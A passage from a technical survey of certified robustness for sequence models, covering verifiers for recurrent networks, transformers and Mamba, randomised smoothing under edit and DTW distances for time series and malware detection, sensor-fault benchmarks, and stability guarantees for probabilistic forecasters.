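A certificate for one altered input does not cover an attacker who alters several. In the recurrence with a = 0.9, suppose the prediction changes when the state moves by more than 5ε. No single input can move the state by more than ε, so certifying each input separately succeeds. Ten altered inputs together can move the state by 6.5ε and change the prediction.

Ko and colleagues let every frame change in their main experiment, and Ryou and colleagues did the same in their tests of model size. *RNN-Guard* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2023) came later, although it presents its verifier for this multi-frame case as the first certified defence of its kind. Its contributions are a tighter enclosure that takes little extra computation and a training method that uses the enclosure.

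RNN-Guard starts from a zonotope, which describes each variable as a central value plus multiples of shared error terms between −1 and 1. Two variables that depend on the same error term stay linked, as they do with linear bounds. But a zonotope can include impossible values. In the earlier example with inputs between −2 and 2, the upper line reaches 1.25 at an input of 2, where tanh is only about 0.96. RNN-Guard also keeps a plain interval for each variable and uses whichever limit is tighter.

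For one LSTM trained on film reviews, this raised the certified share from 6.8% to 14.8%. The running time for the whole test set of about 4,800 samples stayed at 74 seconds. For GRUs, the gain was at most about one percentage point.

Training made a much larger difference. Zhang and colleagues trained networks to classify even the enclosure's worst case correctly when every value in every word's numerical representation could change by up to 0.03. On film reviews, the certified share for an LSTM with 32 units rose from 0.4% to 65%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 75% to 74%. Each pass through the data took about 370 times as long. On Yelp reviews, the same kind of network reached 66% certified accuracy but lost seven percentage points of ordinary accuracy. Positive and negative reviews are equally common in that dataset, so a classifier that always gives the same answer would have a certified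 accuracy of 50%.

The certificates cover small shifts in these numerical representations. Replacing a word usually causes a larger shift, and Zhang and colleagues leave such attacks to future work.

### Compared with randomised smoothing

These verifiers do not sample, so their certificates apply to the original network, and an operator has no failure probabilities to add up over a long stream. The guarantee still assumes exact arithmetic, and Xie and Alanwar point out that it does not automatically hold for a deployed network that rounds its calculations.

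Bound propagation can also use fading memory. In the recurrence with a = 0.9, a change made 100 steps ago has shrunk to less than 0.003% of its original size, and the verifier counts it at that reduced size. Smoothing treats the base model as unknown, so it has to count the old change in full. As the sequence grows, a given radius therefore covers a smaller change per item.

This approach is restricted to small models and short sequences. Prover's largest network had four layers of 256 units, and its image tests used at most seven frames. Smoothing does not limit the network's size. An operator who resets the hidden state at fixed intervals can use the earlier bound for separate sessions.

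### Transformers

Most recent language models are transformers, which use attention instead of a hidden state. Attention compares each token (a word or part of one) with the others in its context and takes a weighted average of their contents. The softmax function turns the comparison scores into weights that add up to 1, so changing one token can change all the weights.

*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) solves one part of the verification problem exactly by calculating the lowest value that the weighted average can take when each score lies within a given range. In the worst case, the tokens with the smallest values have their highest allowed scores, and the rest have their lowest. After sorting the K tokens by value, the verifier needs to check only K + 1 ways to divide them into these two groups, instead of 2^K combinations.

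This raised the certified share from 47% to 93% at ε = 0.03 for a small model that reads each image as 49 tokens and tells handwritten zeros from ones. With all ten digits, 16 tokens and ε = 0.02, the share rose only from 3% to 13%.

On synthetic data, the share of examples certified fell from 18% with four tokens to 0.7% with 16 and zero with 32. The main cause seems to be that the longer examples were closer to the decision boundary to begin with, rather than that the bounds were looser. Between four and 32 tokens, the margin left after the best attack fell from 0.25 to 0.07, while the average gap between that margin and the certified one widened only from 0.46 to 0.53. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi prove that no method can improve on their bound using the score ranges alone, so narrowing the gap requires information about how the scores vary together.

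*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes how to carry enclosures through pretrained transformers the size of BERT-tiny and GPT-2. The method relies on the fact that these models rescale their internal values at every layer, which limits the width of the enclosure regardless of depth or the size of the attack. The limit is still wide. In a model with 768 values per token, such as the smallest GPT-2, a rescaled value can lie anywhere between about −28 and 28 before the layer's own scaling, although its typical size is about 1.

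### State-space models

State-space models such as Mamba also use a recurrent state, but update it more simply. Each number in Mamba's state follows h_t = a_t·h_{t−1} + u_t, where the model calculates u_t and a_t, which is between 0 and 1, from recent inputs and not from the state. Xie and Alanwar prove that, given ranges for a_t and u_t, interval arithmetic adds no looseness from one step to the next in such a recurrence, so any looseness comes from calculating those ranges.

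As a result, the pattern found in LSTMs reverses in Mamba. The certified radius for a single word was 10 to 18 times larger for a word 1,024 words away than for the last word, because distant words matter less.

The same property allows certificates for contexts of unlimited length. If a is at most 0.9 and each new input lies between −1 and 1, a state between −10 and 10 can never leave that range. Xie and Alanwar extend this idea to multilayer networks that read a review after any number of copies of a fixed passage. The review and each copy may contain different synonym substitutions. After special training, a simplified GRU classified 84% of unaltered reviews correctly and had a certificate covering any number of copies for 72%.

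These networks had only two layers of width 64, and their guarantee depended partly on forgetting earlier input. Training capped their memory at about 512 words, and their state contained no detectable trace of a review after 4,096 neutral words. On a separate task that required memory, capping it at twice the span the task needed preserved the certificates and most of the performance. Contexts that could mix eight or more different words in any order received no certificates.

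A model trained on short sequences can have a weakness that appears only on long ones. In Mamba, a stored number that fades slowly also responds slowly to new input. If it keeps a fraction a = 0.9999 of its value at each word, it moves only 5% of the way to its final level after 512 words, but 99% after 50,000. Training can therefore slow the response to an attack, which makes the effect look smaller on short sequences, without reducing the eventual damage. Xie and Alanwar prevent this by calculating the training penalty for an unlimited context.

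Humphries and Midgley (2026), in *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models*, address a related problem for every possible input instead of one repeated passage. They study a version of Mamba in which each new state is a weighted average of the old state and a target calculated from the input. An attack can alter both the target and the timescale, which sets the weights. An earlier bound on the resulting error grew with the length of the sequence unless the timescale had a positive minimum. If the target changes by at most η and always lies between −M and M, and the timescale changes by at most a factor e^ρ, the new bound is

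η + 2M(e^ρ − 1)

at every length. It works because a small timescale reduces the error added at each step as well as the rate at which old errors fade. With M = 1, η = 0 and ρ = 0.01, the bound is 0.020, and the worst error found by a numerical search was 0.010.

This accuracy did not extend to the whole model. Humphries and Midgley trained two small networks on one day of stock-market order data to predict price changes. Their bounds for a complete layer block were about 300,000 to 3 million times the effect of the strongest attacks they found, mostly because the bounds covered every possible input at once. A local bound, which covered only small changes around a particular recorded input, was at most 13 times the attack's effect.

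A more stable hidden state does not guarantee better forecasts. *Regularity and Stability Properties of Selective SSMs with Discontinuous Gating* (2025) reports that a training penalty kept the state of a Mamba-based forecaster slightly smaller in all 35 combinations of dataset and input corruption. The forecasting error did not change, because the surrounding layers already absorbed much of the disturbance.

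## What counts as a small change to a time series

The certificates for recurrent networks, like most of those for smoothing, compare a clean sequence with an altered one position by position, usually combining the differences into a Euclidean distance. For a time series, this can rank changes in an order that makes little sense to the people who use the data.

Euclidean distance can treat a timing error that few people would notice as a larger change than a false trend. If 50 sensor readings are all zero except for one pulse of height 1, and the pulse arrives one step late, two readings change by 1 each and the distance is √2, or about 1.41. Adding an upward drift of 0.005 per step to 50 readings of zero turns a flat series into a rising one, but the distance is only about 1.0 and no reading changes by more than 0.25.

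### Dynamic time warping and edit distance

Dynamic time warping (DTW) allows for differences in timing before it compares values. An alignment pairs the readings of two series in order, matching first with first and last with last. Every reading in between has one or more partners. The total difference for an alignment is the square root of the sum of the squared differences within its pairs, and the DTW distance is the smallest total difference over all alignments.

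Compare (0, 0, 3, 0, 0) with (0, 0, 0, 2, 0). Their Euclidean distance is √(9 + 4), or about 3.6. The cheapest alignment pairs the second zero of the first series with both the second and third zeros of the other, then 3 with 2, then the two remaining zeros with the final zero. Only the pair of 3 and 2 differs, so the DTW distance is 1. Pairing readings by position is also a permitted alignment, which means that the DTW distance is never larger than the Euclidean one. Users often add a band that allows pairs only between readings at most w steps apart. (Here w is the width of this band, not the length of the model's window.)

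Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. It is used for sequences of symbols, such as bytes or words, where subtracting one item from another has no meaning. Inserting one byte at the start of a file can change the byte at almost every position, but the edit distance is 1.

The table compares the three distances for series of 50 readings. DTW uses w = 4, and edit distance treats each distinct value as a symbol.

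| Change | Euclidean | DTW | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse of height 1 moves by one step | 1.41 | 0 | 2 |
| The same pulse lasts nine steps instead of one | 2.83 | 0 | 8 |
| Pulse drops from 1 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Flat series gains a drift of 0.005 per step | 1.0 | 1.0 | 49 |

Under DTW, the delay no longer adds to the distance, but the drift still does. DTW also treats a pulse of nine steps as identical to a pulse of one. That may be right for a gesture that people make at different speeds, but if a pump should run for one minute, a nine-minute run may be the fault a monitor has to find.

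### Smoothing by random deletion

Randomised smoothing can certify robustness under edit distance if the noise deletes items instead of adding numbers to them. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) deletes each item of a sequence independently with probability p, runs the base model on what is left, and takes a vote over many such runs.

Suppose an attacker substitutes r items. With probability pʳ the noise deletes all of them, leaving the same sequence as it would have without the attack. The winning class's share of the vote can therefore fall by at most 1 − pʳ. If its share was μ, a two-class model keeps its answer as long as μ − 1 + pʳ is at least one half. Huang and colleagues prove that the same bound holds for any mixture of r insertions, deletions and substitutions. The usual Neyman-Pearson argument is intractable for edit distance, so their proof matches random deletions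 of the original and attacked sequences through their longest common subsequence. It also shows that the noise need not use the same kinds of edit as the attack, since deletions alone protect against insertions.

They tested the method on malware detection, where attackers often insert bytes into a program to disguise it. With p = 99.5%, which keeps only one byte in 200, the detector classified 96.5% of files correctly, compared with 98.9% for an ordinary detector. Certified accuracy was 91% at an edit distance of 128 bytes. The median certified radius was 137 bytes, about 0.06% of the file. The formula limits the radius to 138 bytes at this deletion rate, even when the vote is unanimous, so at least half of the files were within one byte of the maximum. On a second collection of files, p = 99% reduced accuracy to 86.9% and gave a median certified radius of 68 bytes.

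To cover six edits, the noise has to delete about 90% of the items. Large files contain enough redundant information to withstand this, but a short window of sensor readings may not, because only about five readings out of 50 would remain.

### Certified classifiers for time series

Other researchers kept Gaussian noise and Euclidean distance and tried to get larger radii. In *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2024) train one network on noisy series in which a random mask has set about 10% of the readings to zero. At prediction time, they average the network's outputs for each noisy copy over five fixed masks before counting the vote. Averaging makes the outputs vary less, so more noisy copies agree. A conventional ensemble of five networks has a similar effect but takes about five times as long to train.

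On a set of chlorine measurements, with σ = 0.4 and a convolutional network, the average certified radius rose from 0.243 to 0.540, while accuracy stayed at about 60%. The conventional ensemble reached a radius of 0.361. On a simulated dataset, however, the same masks and noise level reduced the average radius from 0.902 to 0.776 and accuracy from 99.7% to 91.0%. Dong and colleagues advise against using the method for recurrent networks, which are more sensitive to missing values.

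A Euclidean radius of 0.540 allows each of the 166 chlorine readings to change by about 0.04. It does not cover a one-step delay in a pulse of height 0.4, because that delay moves the series a distance of 0.57.

If the kind of distortion is known, the defender can randomise the distortion itself. For a straight drift, the defender adds a drift to each copy of the input, with a slope drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01 per step. An attacker who adds a further drift only shifts the distribution of slopes, so the formula of Cohen and colleagues applies to the slope. If 90% of the copies agree in a two-class problem, the prediction is stable against any added slope up to 0.0128. Over 50 readings, that is a Euclidean change of about 2.6, four times the radius of 0.64 that ordinary noise with σ = 0.5 gives at the same level of agreement. The guarantee covers only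 straight drifts, so it no longer applies if the attacker bends the line slightly.

Franco, Spiegelberg and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteeing Robustness Against Real-World Perturbations In Time Series Classification Using Conformalized Randomized Smoothing*, extend smoothing to arbitrary transformations and combine it with conformal prediction, which for a classifier returns a set of labels. Certified bounds on the score that determines whether a label enters the set can preserve the conformal guarantee under attack, but loose bounds make the sets larger (*Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, 2025). On an automotive classifier, Franco and colleagues found that their method was more robust to several kinds and degrees of distortion than standard conformal predictors. It can also bound performance under new operating conditions by calibrating on differences between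 configurations in the training data.

### A certificate for dynamic time warping

DTW matters for security because attackers can use it too. *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain* (Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa, 2022) uses random alignments to generate varied adversarial examples. *Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026), presented at NeurIPS in 2025, gives the first certificate against such attacks, for detectors that flag unusual behaviour in a window of readings.

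An anomaly detector scores each window and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. Liu and colleagues use the median score over 1,000 copies of the window with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, because the score may have no upper limit and a few extreme values could dominate an average. As with the percentiles of an agent's total reward, an attack of Euclidean length r can move the median only between the Φ(−r/σ) and Φ(r/σ) quantiles of the clean window's noisy scores. If σ = 0.5 and 90% of the noisy copies score above the threshold, an attack of length up to 0.64 cannot turn off the alarm, as in the two-class example for images.

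The next step converts this Euclidean radius into a DTW radius using the Keogh lower bound, which is a quick way to compute a minimum for the DTW distance between two series. For each time step, the defender finds the highest and lowest clean readings within w steps on either side. These values form an envelope around the clean series. DTW can pair an altered reading only with clean readings in that window, so any distance between the altered reading and the envelope must add to the DTW distance.

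The defender then finds e, the smallest lower bound on DTW distance among all series outside the Euclidean ball of radius r. Any altered series with a DTW distance below e must lie inside the ball, where the detector's decision is already certified. The guarantee covers both missed anomalies and false alarms, and it works with an existing detector without retraining.

An altered series can move some distance from the original without leaving the envelope. Let R be the largest such distance. If r is no larger than R, then e is zero and the certificate gives no protection. For larger r, the published formula is

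e = √(M² + r² − R²) − M,

where M is the largest distance to the edge of the envelope at any single step.

This formula gives too large a radius because its derivation puts the whole excess beyond the envelope into one step, and an attacker can do better by spreading it across steps. Suppose the window has two steps, the envelope allows a change of 1 at each, and r = 2. The formula gives e = 0.73, but changing both readings by 1.41 takes the series to the edge of the ball with a lower bound of only 0.59. In general, the smallest lower bound is r − R. For windows of 50 steps, the published radii can be up to about seven times what the proof supports. The error does not affect which inputs have a positive radius, since both formulas require r to exceed R.

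### How much the conversion loses

The Keogh bound loses some precision because it checks each step separately, but the mismatch between Gaussian noise and changes in timing is a larger problem. In the series with one pulse of height 1 and w = 4, altered readings at nine steps can each take any value from 0 to 1 without leaving the envelope, so R = 3. With 1,000 samples and σ = 0.5, r is at most about 1.23 even if every noisy copy agrees, so the certificate fails for any window that contains such a pulse.

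Tighter lower bounds, which Liu and colleagues suggest could strengthen the guarantee, would help very little for this pulse. The nine-step version of the pulse is 2.83 away in Euclidean distance but has a DTW distance of zero. Any Euclidean ball used to certify a positive DTW radius would have to contain it, so tighter bounds could at best lower the threshold that r must exceed from 3 to 2.83. A substantial improvement would need noise that changes timing as well as values.

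The experiments used three detectors on eight datasets, including spacecraft telemetry, server loads and credit-card transactions, with windows of 50 steps and w = 4. The share of windows with a positive radius ranged from 11% to almost 100%, and the published mean radius was between 0.01 and 0.35. Wider bands and longer windows both reduced the share. For one detector on the server data, it fell from 83% at w = 2 to 71% at w = 10, and from 78% to 41% at w = 4 when the window grew from 50 to 200 steps.

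A credit-card detector had the highest certified share, 99.86%, but its F1-score fell from 0.192 to 0.003 after smoothing. The F1-score combines missed anomalies and false alarms into one measure, on which 1 is perfect. Another detector did better on water data, certifying 99.46% of windows and keeping its F1-score of about 0.51.

Some of the published radii are also inconsistent with the stated settings. A DTW radius cannot exceed the Euclidean radius it is derived from, which is at most 1.23 for 1,000 samples and σ = 0.5. Three of the reported maxima are above 2.2, so the certified shares for those cases are also uncertain.

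Liu and colleagues also attacked one detector with changes of up to 1.0 in DTW distance, using the method of Belkhouja and colleagues. On one dataset, the F1-score under attack was 0.084 without a defence, 0.761 with a Euclidean certified defence and 0.948 with their own. This gain of 18.7 percentage points over the Euclidean defence is their main result, and the gains on the other three datasets were 7 to 11 points. But the attack budget was well above the detector's mean certified radii, so these results are empirical, not guarantees. They also do not show that the DTW certificate caused the gain, because converting a radius leaves the detector's predictions unchanged. The median score and a step that removes noise before scoring are more likely causes.

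### Faults in real sensors

Sensor faults, as well as attackers, can alter readings. In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) compiled eight faults that engineers have documented in industrial sensors. Four change the values (drift, weakened signals, noise and spikes), two stretch or compress time, and two remove information (a stuck sensor and missing data). They applied each fault to the 96 hours of history that a forecasting model reads, left the values to be predicted unchanged, and measured how much the squared error grew. The data covered air quality, a wind turbine, an electricity transformer and motorway traffic.

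At full strength, these faults are far larger than the changes that certificates usually cover. A spike adds 7.5 standard deviations to one reading, and maximum noise changes one sensor's history by a Euclidean distance of about 9.8. Smoothing with σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples can certify a distance of at most 1.9. The worst data gap removes 48 of the 96 readings. To certify that many deletions, the method of Huang and colleagues would have to delete nearly 99% of each history, leaving one or two readings. Milder faults are easier to cover, but a certificate for small changes does not apply to severe ones.

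Windmann and colleagues also found that protection against one kind of change may not carry over to another. Adversarial training made forecasters less sensitive to faults on the air and turbine data, where noise and other changes in value did the most damage. On the traffic data, where missing and stuck readings were worst, it increased the relative damage, but training on a separate set of related faults helped. The researchers also tested randomised smoothing of trained forecasters, and none of their seven methods worked consistently across all datasets.

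The most harmful fault depended on the task as well as the sensor. Missing or stuck readings were the most harmful when models forecast all seven transformer measurements 96 hours ahead. For all seven models, changes in value were worse when the same inputs were used to forecast only the oil temperature. Stability is also harder to define for forecasts, because when the input history is delayed, the right forecast may be delayed too, rather than unchanged.

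Windmann and colleagues state that their scores cannot certify safety or set operating limits. They tested one fault at a time and did not estimate how often each fault occurs, so an operator would still have to compare the simulated faults with recorded ones.

### Physically possible changes

Physical limits rule out many of the changes inside a Euclidean ball. A tank cannot hold a negative amount of water, and its temperature cannot jump by 50 degrees in a second. If a monitor rejects impossible readings, the attacker has fewer options. An ordinary certificate, which covers the whole ball, remains valid but may be too cautious, because the monitor may reject the worst change in the ball.

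*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that applying the same check to the defender's noisy copies, and discarding the impossible ones before counting votes, can invalidate the certificate. If the check discards nine copies in ten and 90% of the rest vote for one class, only 9% of all copies voted for that class. The smoothing proof limits how fast this 9% can change, but it doesn't directly limit the 90%, because an attack can also change how many copies survive.

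In one of their examples, the input is a single number, the noise has standard deviation σ = 1, and the check keeps only noisy values below −1 or above 1. At an input of −0.1, applying the usual formula to the surviving votes gives a radius of 0.19. This is too large, because the prediction changes at zero, only 0.1 away. Counting the discarded values in the total gives the correct radius of 0.1.

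The usual formula remains valid if the possible inputs form a convex set, meaning that every weighted average of two possible inputs is also possible. Fixed upper and lower limits on each reading satisfy this condition, and so do limits on the change from one reading to the next. A pump that is either off or running at 30% of full speed or more violates the condition, because the average of off and 30% is 15%, a speed at which the pump cannot run.

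Even for convex limits, discarding the noisy copies that break the limit may be impractical. If a flat series may change by at most 0.1 per step and σ = 0.5, only about one in nine pairs of neighbouring noisy readings meets the limit, and almost no complete window of 50 readings does. The defender can more easily repair each copy by moving it to a nearby series that meets the limit before running the model. Khilji and colleagues confirm that the ordinary certificate still applies, because the repair is part of the model.

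Their experiments used images and a simulated control task, not time series. They tested a published image classifier that discards noisy copies on which the model's confidence is 0.9 or less. At a radius of 0.5, the share of images both correctly classified and certified was 60% under the formula based on the votes of the remaining copies, 32% under a valid calculation, and 39% for smoothing without the filter. In a separate search over 128 images, they confirmed 12 cases in which the prediction changed inside the claimed radius.

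### Is a certificate in the wrong distance useful?

Liu and colleagues call Euclidean and similar norms inadequate for time series, since a defence built on them can leave a model vulnerable to changes in timing. The sensor-fault results support the concern that robustness to one kind of change may not help with another. A distance can also treat inputs with different meanings as close. In an example from Huang and colleagues, "He likes cat" is one word away from both "He loves cat" and "He hates cat". A model certified against any one-word change would have to give all three sentences the same label, which is wrong for at least one of them if the task is to identify the speaker's attitude. Recommender systems have the same problem, because one altered purchase may be trivial or may reveal a new interest.

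Euclidean certificates are useful because they give a minimum level of protection that anyone can check, against accidents such as a loose cable or a slow clock as well as attacks. An engineer can calculate how a suspected fault would change a recorded window and compare the result with the radius. For example, if 24 hourly readings follow a smooth daily cycle of amplitude 1, a radius of 0.64 covers a clock error of up to about 42 minutes, but it does not cover even a one-step delay in a sharp pulse of the same height. The DTW certificate also depends on this minimum, since every series it covers lies inside the Euclidean ball.

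This defence holds for a claim about a stated set of changes, but not for a general claim that a model is robust. A Euclidean radius of 0.64 still allows a drift of 0.003 per step over 50 readings, and whether the model should ignore that drift depends on the model's purpose. If a sensor drops a reading and the later ones shift one step earlier to fill the gap, every later value may change, so one lost reading can push the series outside the radius.

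## Stability of probabilistic forecasts

A certificate for a probabilistic forecaster has to limit how far the predicted distribution over future values moves when the input changes. For example, a model might give tomorrow's electricity demand a 10% chance of falling below 80 megawatts and a 10% chance of exceeding 120. Almost any change to the input moves these figures slightly. Guaranteeing that the winning class of a vote stays the same works only for classifiers, which pick from a fixed list of labels.

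### The distance between two forecasts

The 1-Wasserstein distance, W₁, measures this movement in the units of the forecast. It is the average gap between matching quantiles:

W₁ = ∫₀¹ |F⁻¹(u) − G⁻¹(u)| du.

Here F⁻¹(u) is the u-quantile of the first forecast, the value it stays below with probability u, and G⁻¹(u) is the same quantile of the second. Suppose a forecast consists of five equally likely values, 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120, and an attack changes them to 60, 85, 100, 115 and 140. The gaps are 20, 5, 0, 5 and 20, and W₁ is their average, 10. Both forecasts have an average of 100, so comparing the averages would not reveal the attack.

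Total variation distance would be a poor substitute for W₁. If one forecast assigns probability 1 to a demand of 100 and another assigns probability 1 to a demand of 100.1, their total variation distance is 1, the maximum, while W₁ is only 0.1. W₁ also limits how much a decision's expected cost can differ between forecasts. If the cost changes by at most €2 for each unit of demand, its expected values under the two forecasts differ by at most €2 × W₁.

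### Matching changes in input and output

Yoon, Park and colleagues (2022) use this distance to define robustness in *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*. They pair each change to the input with the change it should cause in the forecast. A forecaster is robust if changing the input gives nearly the same forecast as making the paired change to the original forecast.

When an ordinary attack adds small amounts to past readings, the forecast should stay the same. The other case is when a new reading arrives. Suppose a shop forecasts sales on Monday for Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, then adds Tuesday's sales to the history that evening and forecasts again. Once Tuesday is dropped from the old forecast, the two forecasts for Wednesday and Thursday should roughly agree.

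A forecaster is ε-η robust at an input if every change smaller than η leaves W₁ below ε at each future time step. The size of a change is its Euclidean length for an attack, or the distance between a new reading and the model's mean forecast for that reading.

The definition requires stability but not accuracy, so a model that always returns the same distribution satisfies it perfectly. But a bound on W₁ also limits how much an attack can increase a forecast's expected absolute error. If that error is 8 megawatts without an attack and W₁ is at most 3 megawatts, the error under attack is at most 11 megawatts.

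### Smoothing past readings

To smooth a forecaster, Yoon and colleagues add independent Gaussian noise to each past reading, draw one possible future from the base model, and repeat with fresh noise. Together, these futures form the smoothed forecast.

The proof goes back to probabilities between 0 and 1, for which the half-space argument of Cohen and colleagues works. For any threshold r, let G(r) be the probability that the smoothed forecast is at most r. The argument limits how fast an attack can change G(r). Adding up these limits over all thresholds gives a limit on W₁, because the area between two cumulative probability curves equals the average gap between their quantiles. The result, Theorem 1 of the paper, states that for very small attacks W₁ grows per unit of attack length by at most

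(1/σ) ∫ φ(Φ⁻¹(G(r))) dr,

where φ is the bell-shaped density of the standard normal distribution. If the smoothed forecast is itself normal with standard deviation s, this rate is simply s/σ.

Doubling the noise halves the factor 1/σ but reduces the bound on the rate by less than half, because noise also widens the forecast and so increases s. For example, if a model forecasts the latest reading plus or minus a standard deviation of 1, raising that reading by 0.1 raises the whole forecast by 0.1, with or without smoothing. The true rate is therefore 1 throughout, while the bound falls from 2.24 at σ = 0.5 to 1.12 at σ = 2. Smoothing helps most when a model reacts abruptly. If the base forecast jumps from 0 to 100 when the input crosses some boundary, a tiny attack can move it by 100, but with σ = 1, an attack of length 0.1 can move the smoothed forecast by at most 4.

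Theorem 1 is local. It gives a rate of change at the current input, not a limit on the change from an attack of a given size. The same argument also yields a limit for any size, though the paper does not include the calculation. If G(r) is p before an attack of size d, it must lie between Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + d/σ) afterwards. Integrating the larger of the two possible changes over all thresholds r gives a bound on W₁.

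Yoon and colleagues give a guarantee for attacks of any size, but its constant is very large. The guarantee also requires a condition on the forecast's tails, the probabilities of extreme values. For every possible input, theSAME function q(r) must limit the probability that the forecast exceeds r in absolute value, and the area under q must be finite. Normal, negative binomial and most Student's t forecasts meet this condition if their means and spreads stay within fixed limits. A model that repeats the latest reading does not, because that reading could be arbitrarily large, even though the model's forecasts are perfectly stable. Capping the forecast at a physical maximum, such as the capacity of a power line, would satisfy the condition.

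The constant is the area under q, divided by σ and multiplied by the average length of a standard noise vector. That length grows roughly as the square root of the number of readings and is 9.8 for 96 readings. The proof could instead use the average size of the noise along the direction of the attack, which is only 0.8 for a window of any length, because noise in other directions doesn't matter.

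The table compares the limits on W₁ for σ = 0.5, 96 readings and a normal smoothed forecast with a standard deviation of 1. The results for the published constant are for a base model whose mean always lies between −3 and 3 and whose standard deviation never exceeds 1.

| Attack length | Rate from Theorem 1 × length (not a guarantee) | Limit from the calculation above | Limit from the published constant |
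|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 107 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 215 |

Under these assumptions, two forecasts can differ by at most about 6.3, so the published constant gives a vacuous bound in every row. The local rate is accurate for small attacks but too low for large ones.

All these limits treat each future time step separately, which can hide a large change in the forecast as a whole. Suppose demand on each of two days is equally likely to be 0 or 100. The two-day total is 0 or 200 if both days always have the same demand, but exactly 100 if they always have opposite demand. The W₁ distance between these two forecasts is zero on each day, yet a warehouse would plan for them very differently. Total variation distance partly addresses this problem because the smoothed model draws complete futures from noisy histories. An attack of length d can therefore change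 the probability of any event, including a two-day total above 150, by at most erf(d/(2√2σ)). Other certificates for whole trajectories need further methods.

Yoon and colleagues note that the theorem also holds if the defender first converts the series into another form, such as its frequencies, and adds the noise there. An ordinary Fourier transform preserves Euclidean length, so adding noise to the frequencies changes the guarantee only if some frequencies get more noise than others.

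### When a forecaster reads its own predictions

Many forecasters are autoregressive, meaning that they predict one step at a time and treat each prediction as a new reading. For example, if a model always forecasts 90% of the latest value, a reading of 100 leads to forecasts of 90, 81, and so on. If a faulty meter reports 120 instead of 100, the first two forecasts become 108 and 97.2. Every later forecast carries part of that single error, as in the recurrence with a = 0.9.

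To limit this effect, Yoon and colleagues add noise to the new reading and to the model's own predictions, but not to the older history. Before each step, the method draws fresh noise for these values and runs the model many times. The predictions form the forecast for that step, and their average becomes the next input. This does not change the error in the 90% model, because positive and negative noise cancel in the average. The method helps when a model overreacts to particular values, such as a reading far outside the usual range.

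Feeding back the average can make distant forecasts look far too certain, a side effect not discussed in the paper. An ordinary autoregressive forecaster draws a random value at each step and builds on it, so uncertainty accumulates. If each step adds an independent change with a standard deviation of 1, the forecast for the 25th step has a standard deviation of 5. The smoothed version starts each step from an average instead, so with σ = 1 its standard deviation is about 1.4 at both the second step and the 25th.

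This method guarantees that the old and new forecasts differ by at most a constant times the surprise in the new reading, but the constant can grow quickly with the horizon. If smoothing limits the response at each step to c times the change in its inputs, the first new forecast moves by at most c times the surprise. That forecast becomes an input, so the bound on the input change grows by a factor of 1 + c at each step. For c = 0.5, the limit is 0.5 times the surprise at the first forecast, 19 times at the tenth and 5,600 times at the 24th. Much of this growth occurs because the proof adds the lengths of input changes that should be combined as a Euclidean norm. Replacing 1 + c with √(1 + c²) lowers the limits at the tenth and 24th forecasts to 1.4 and 6.5 times the surprise.

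Consistency is desirable when a meter has failed, because the forecast should hardly move in response to a faulty reading. But if demand really has doubled, a forecast that stays close to yesterday's is wrong. The guarantee is the same in both cases.

### Experiments with DeepAR

Yoon and colleagues tested both methods on DeepAR, an autoregressive recurrent network that forecasts by sampling possible futures. The data were exchange rates, road traffic, electricity consumption and daily series from the M4 forecasting competition. The models forecast 14 to 30 steps ahead from a history four times as long. The researchers then used a gradient-based attack to alter the history and push a chosen step of the forecast away from its original value.

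The attack's size measures relative change. A size of 1.0, spread evenly over 96 hourly readings, changes each by about 10%. The noise is also relative, so σ = 0.5 means a standard deviation of half the reading. Smoothing used σ = 0.5, except on the electricity data, where σ was 0.1. Noisy training used σ = 0.1 throughout. The table gives the error of the average forecast at the last step as a share of the true values, so lower is better.

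| Data | Attack size | Ordinary model | Smoothing | Noisy training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates | 0 | 0.036 | 0.043 | 0.022 | 0.023 |
| Exchange rates | 1.0 | 0.210 | 0.192 | 0.117 | 0.099 |
| M4 daily | 0 | 0.062 | 0.065 | 0.056 | 0.055 |
| M4 daily | 1.0 | 0.376 | 0.327 | 0.219 | 0.194 |
| Traffic | 0 | 0.183 | 0.229 | 0.179 | 0.213 |
| Traffic | 1.0 | 0.435 | 0.389 | 0.378 | 0.348 |
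| Electricity | 0 | 0.093 | 0.093 | 0.086 | 0.086 |
| Electricity | 1.0 | 0.403 | 0.401 | 0.306 | 0.307 |

At this attack size, noisy training reduced the error more than smoothing did on all four datasets, although it carries no guarantee by itself. It also slightly improved forecasts when there was no attack, which Yoon and colleagues had not expected. Against an attack of size 1.4 on the M4 data, however, the noise-trained model had an error of 0.493, worse than the ordinary model's 0.442. Smoothing alone reduced the ordinary model's error to 0.392.

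In the tests with a new reading, the researchers multiplied that reading by a factor and measured how much the average forecasts for the same dates changed. When the reading was twice its true value, the exchange-rate forecasts changed by 0.150 for the ordinary model, 0.101 with smoothing, 0.036 with noisy training and 0.034 with both. When the reading was correct, smoothing made the forecasts less consistent, with changes of 0.024 instead of 0.003.

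These figures measure errors and changes under particular attacks. Yoon and colleagues call the smoothed models certified, but they do not compute a certified bound for any forecast. The bounds would have been loose at their settings. For a normally distributed forecast with a standard deviation of 20% of its value, the any-size calculation above limits the change from an attack of size 1.0 only to 64% of that value at σ = 0.5, and to 384% at σ = 0.1.

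Relative noise also creates a gap between the theory and the experiments. The theorem assumes that the noise around the original and altered inputs has the same spread, but the defender scales the noise by the readings received, which the attacker controls. With σ = 0.5, lowering a reading from 100 to 1 shrinks the scale of its noise from 50 to 0.5. To keep the guarantee, the defender would have to fix the scale in advance, for instance from the meter's normal range.

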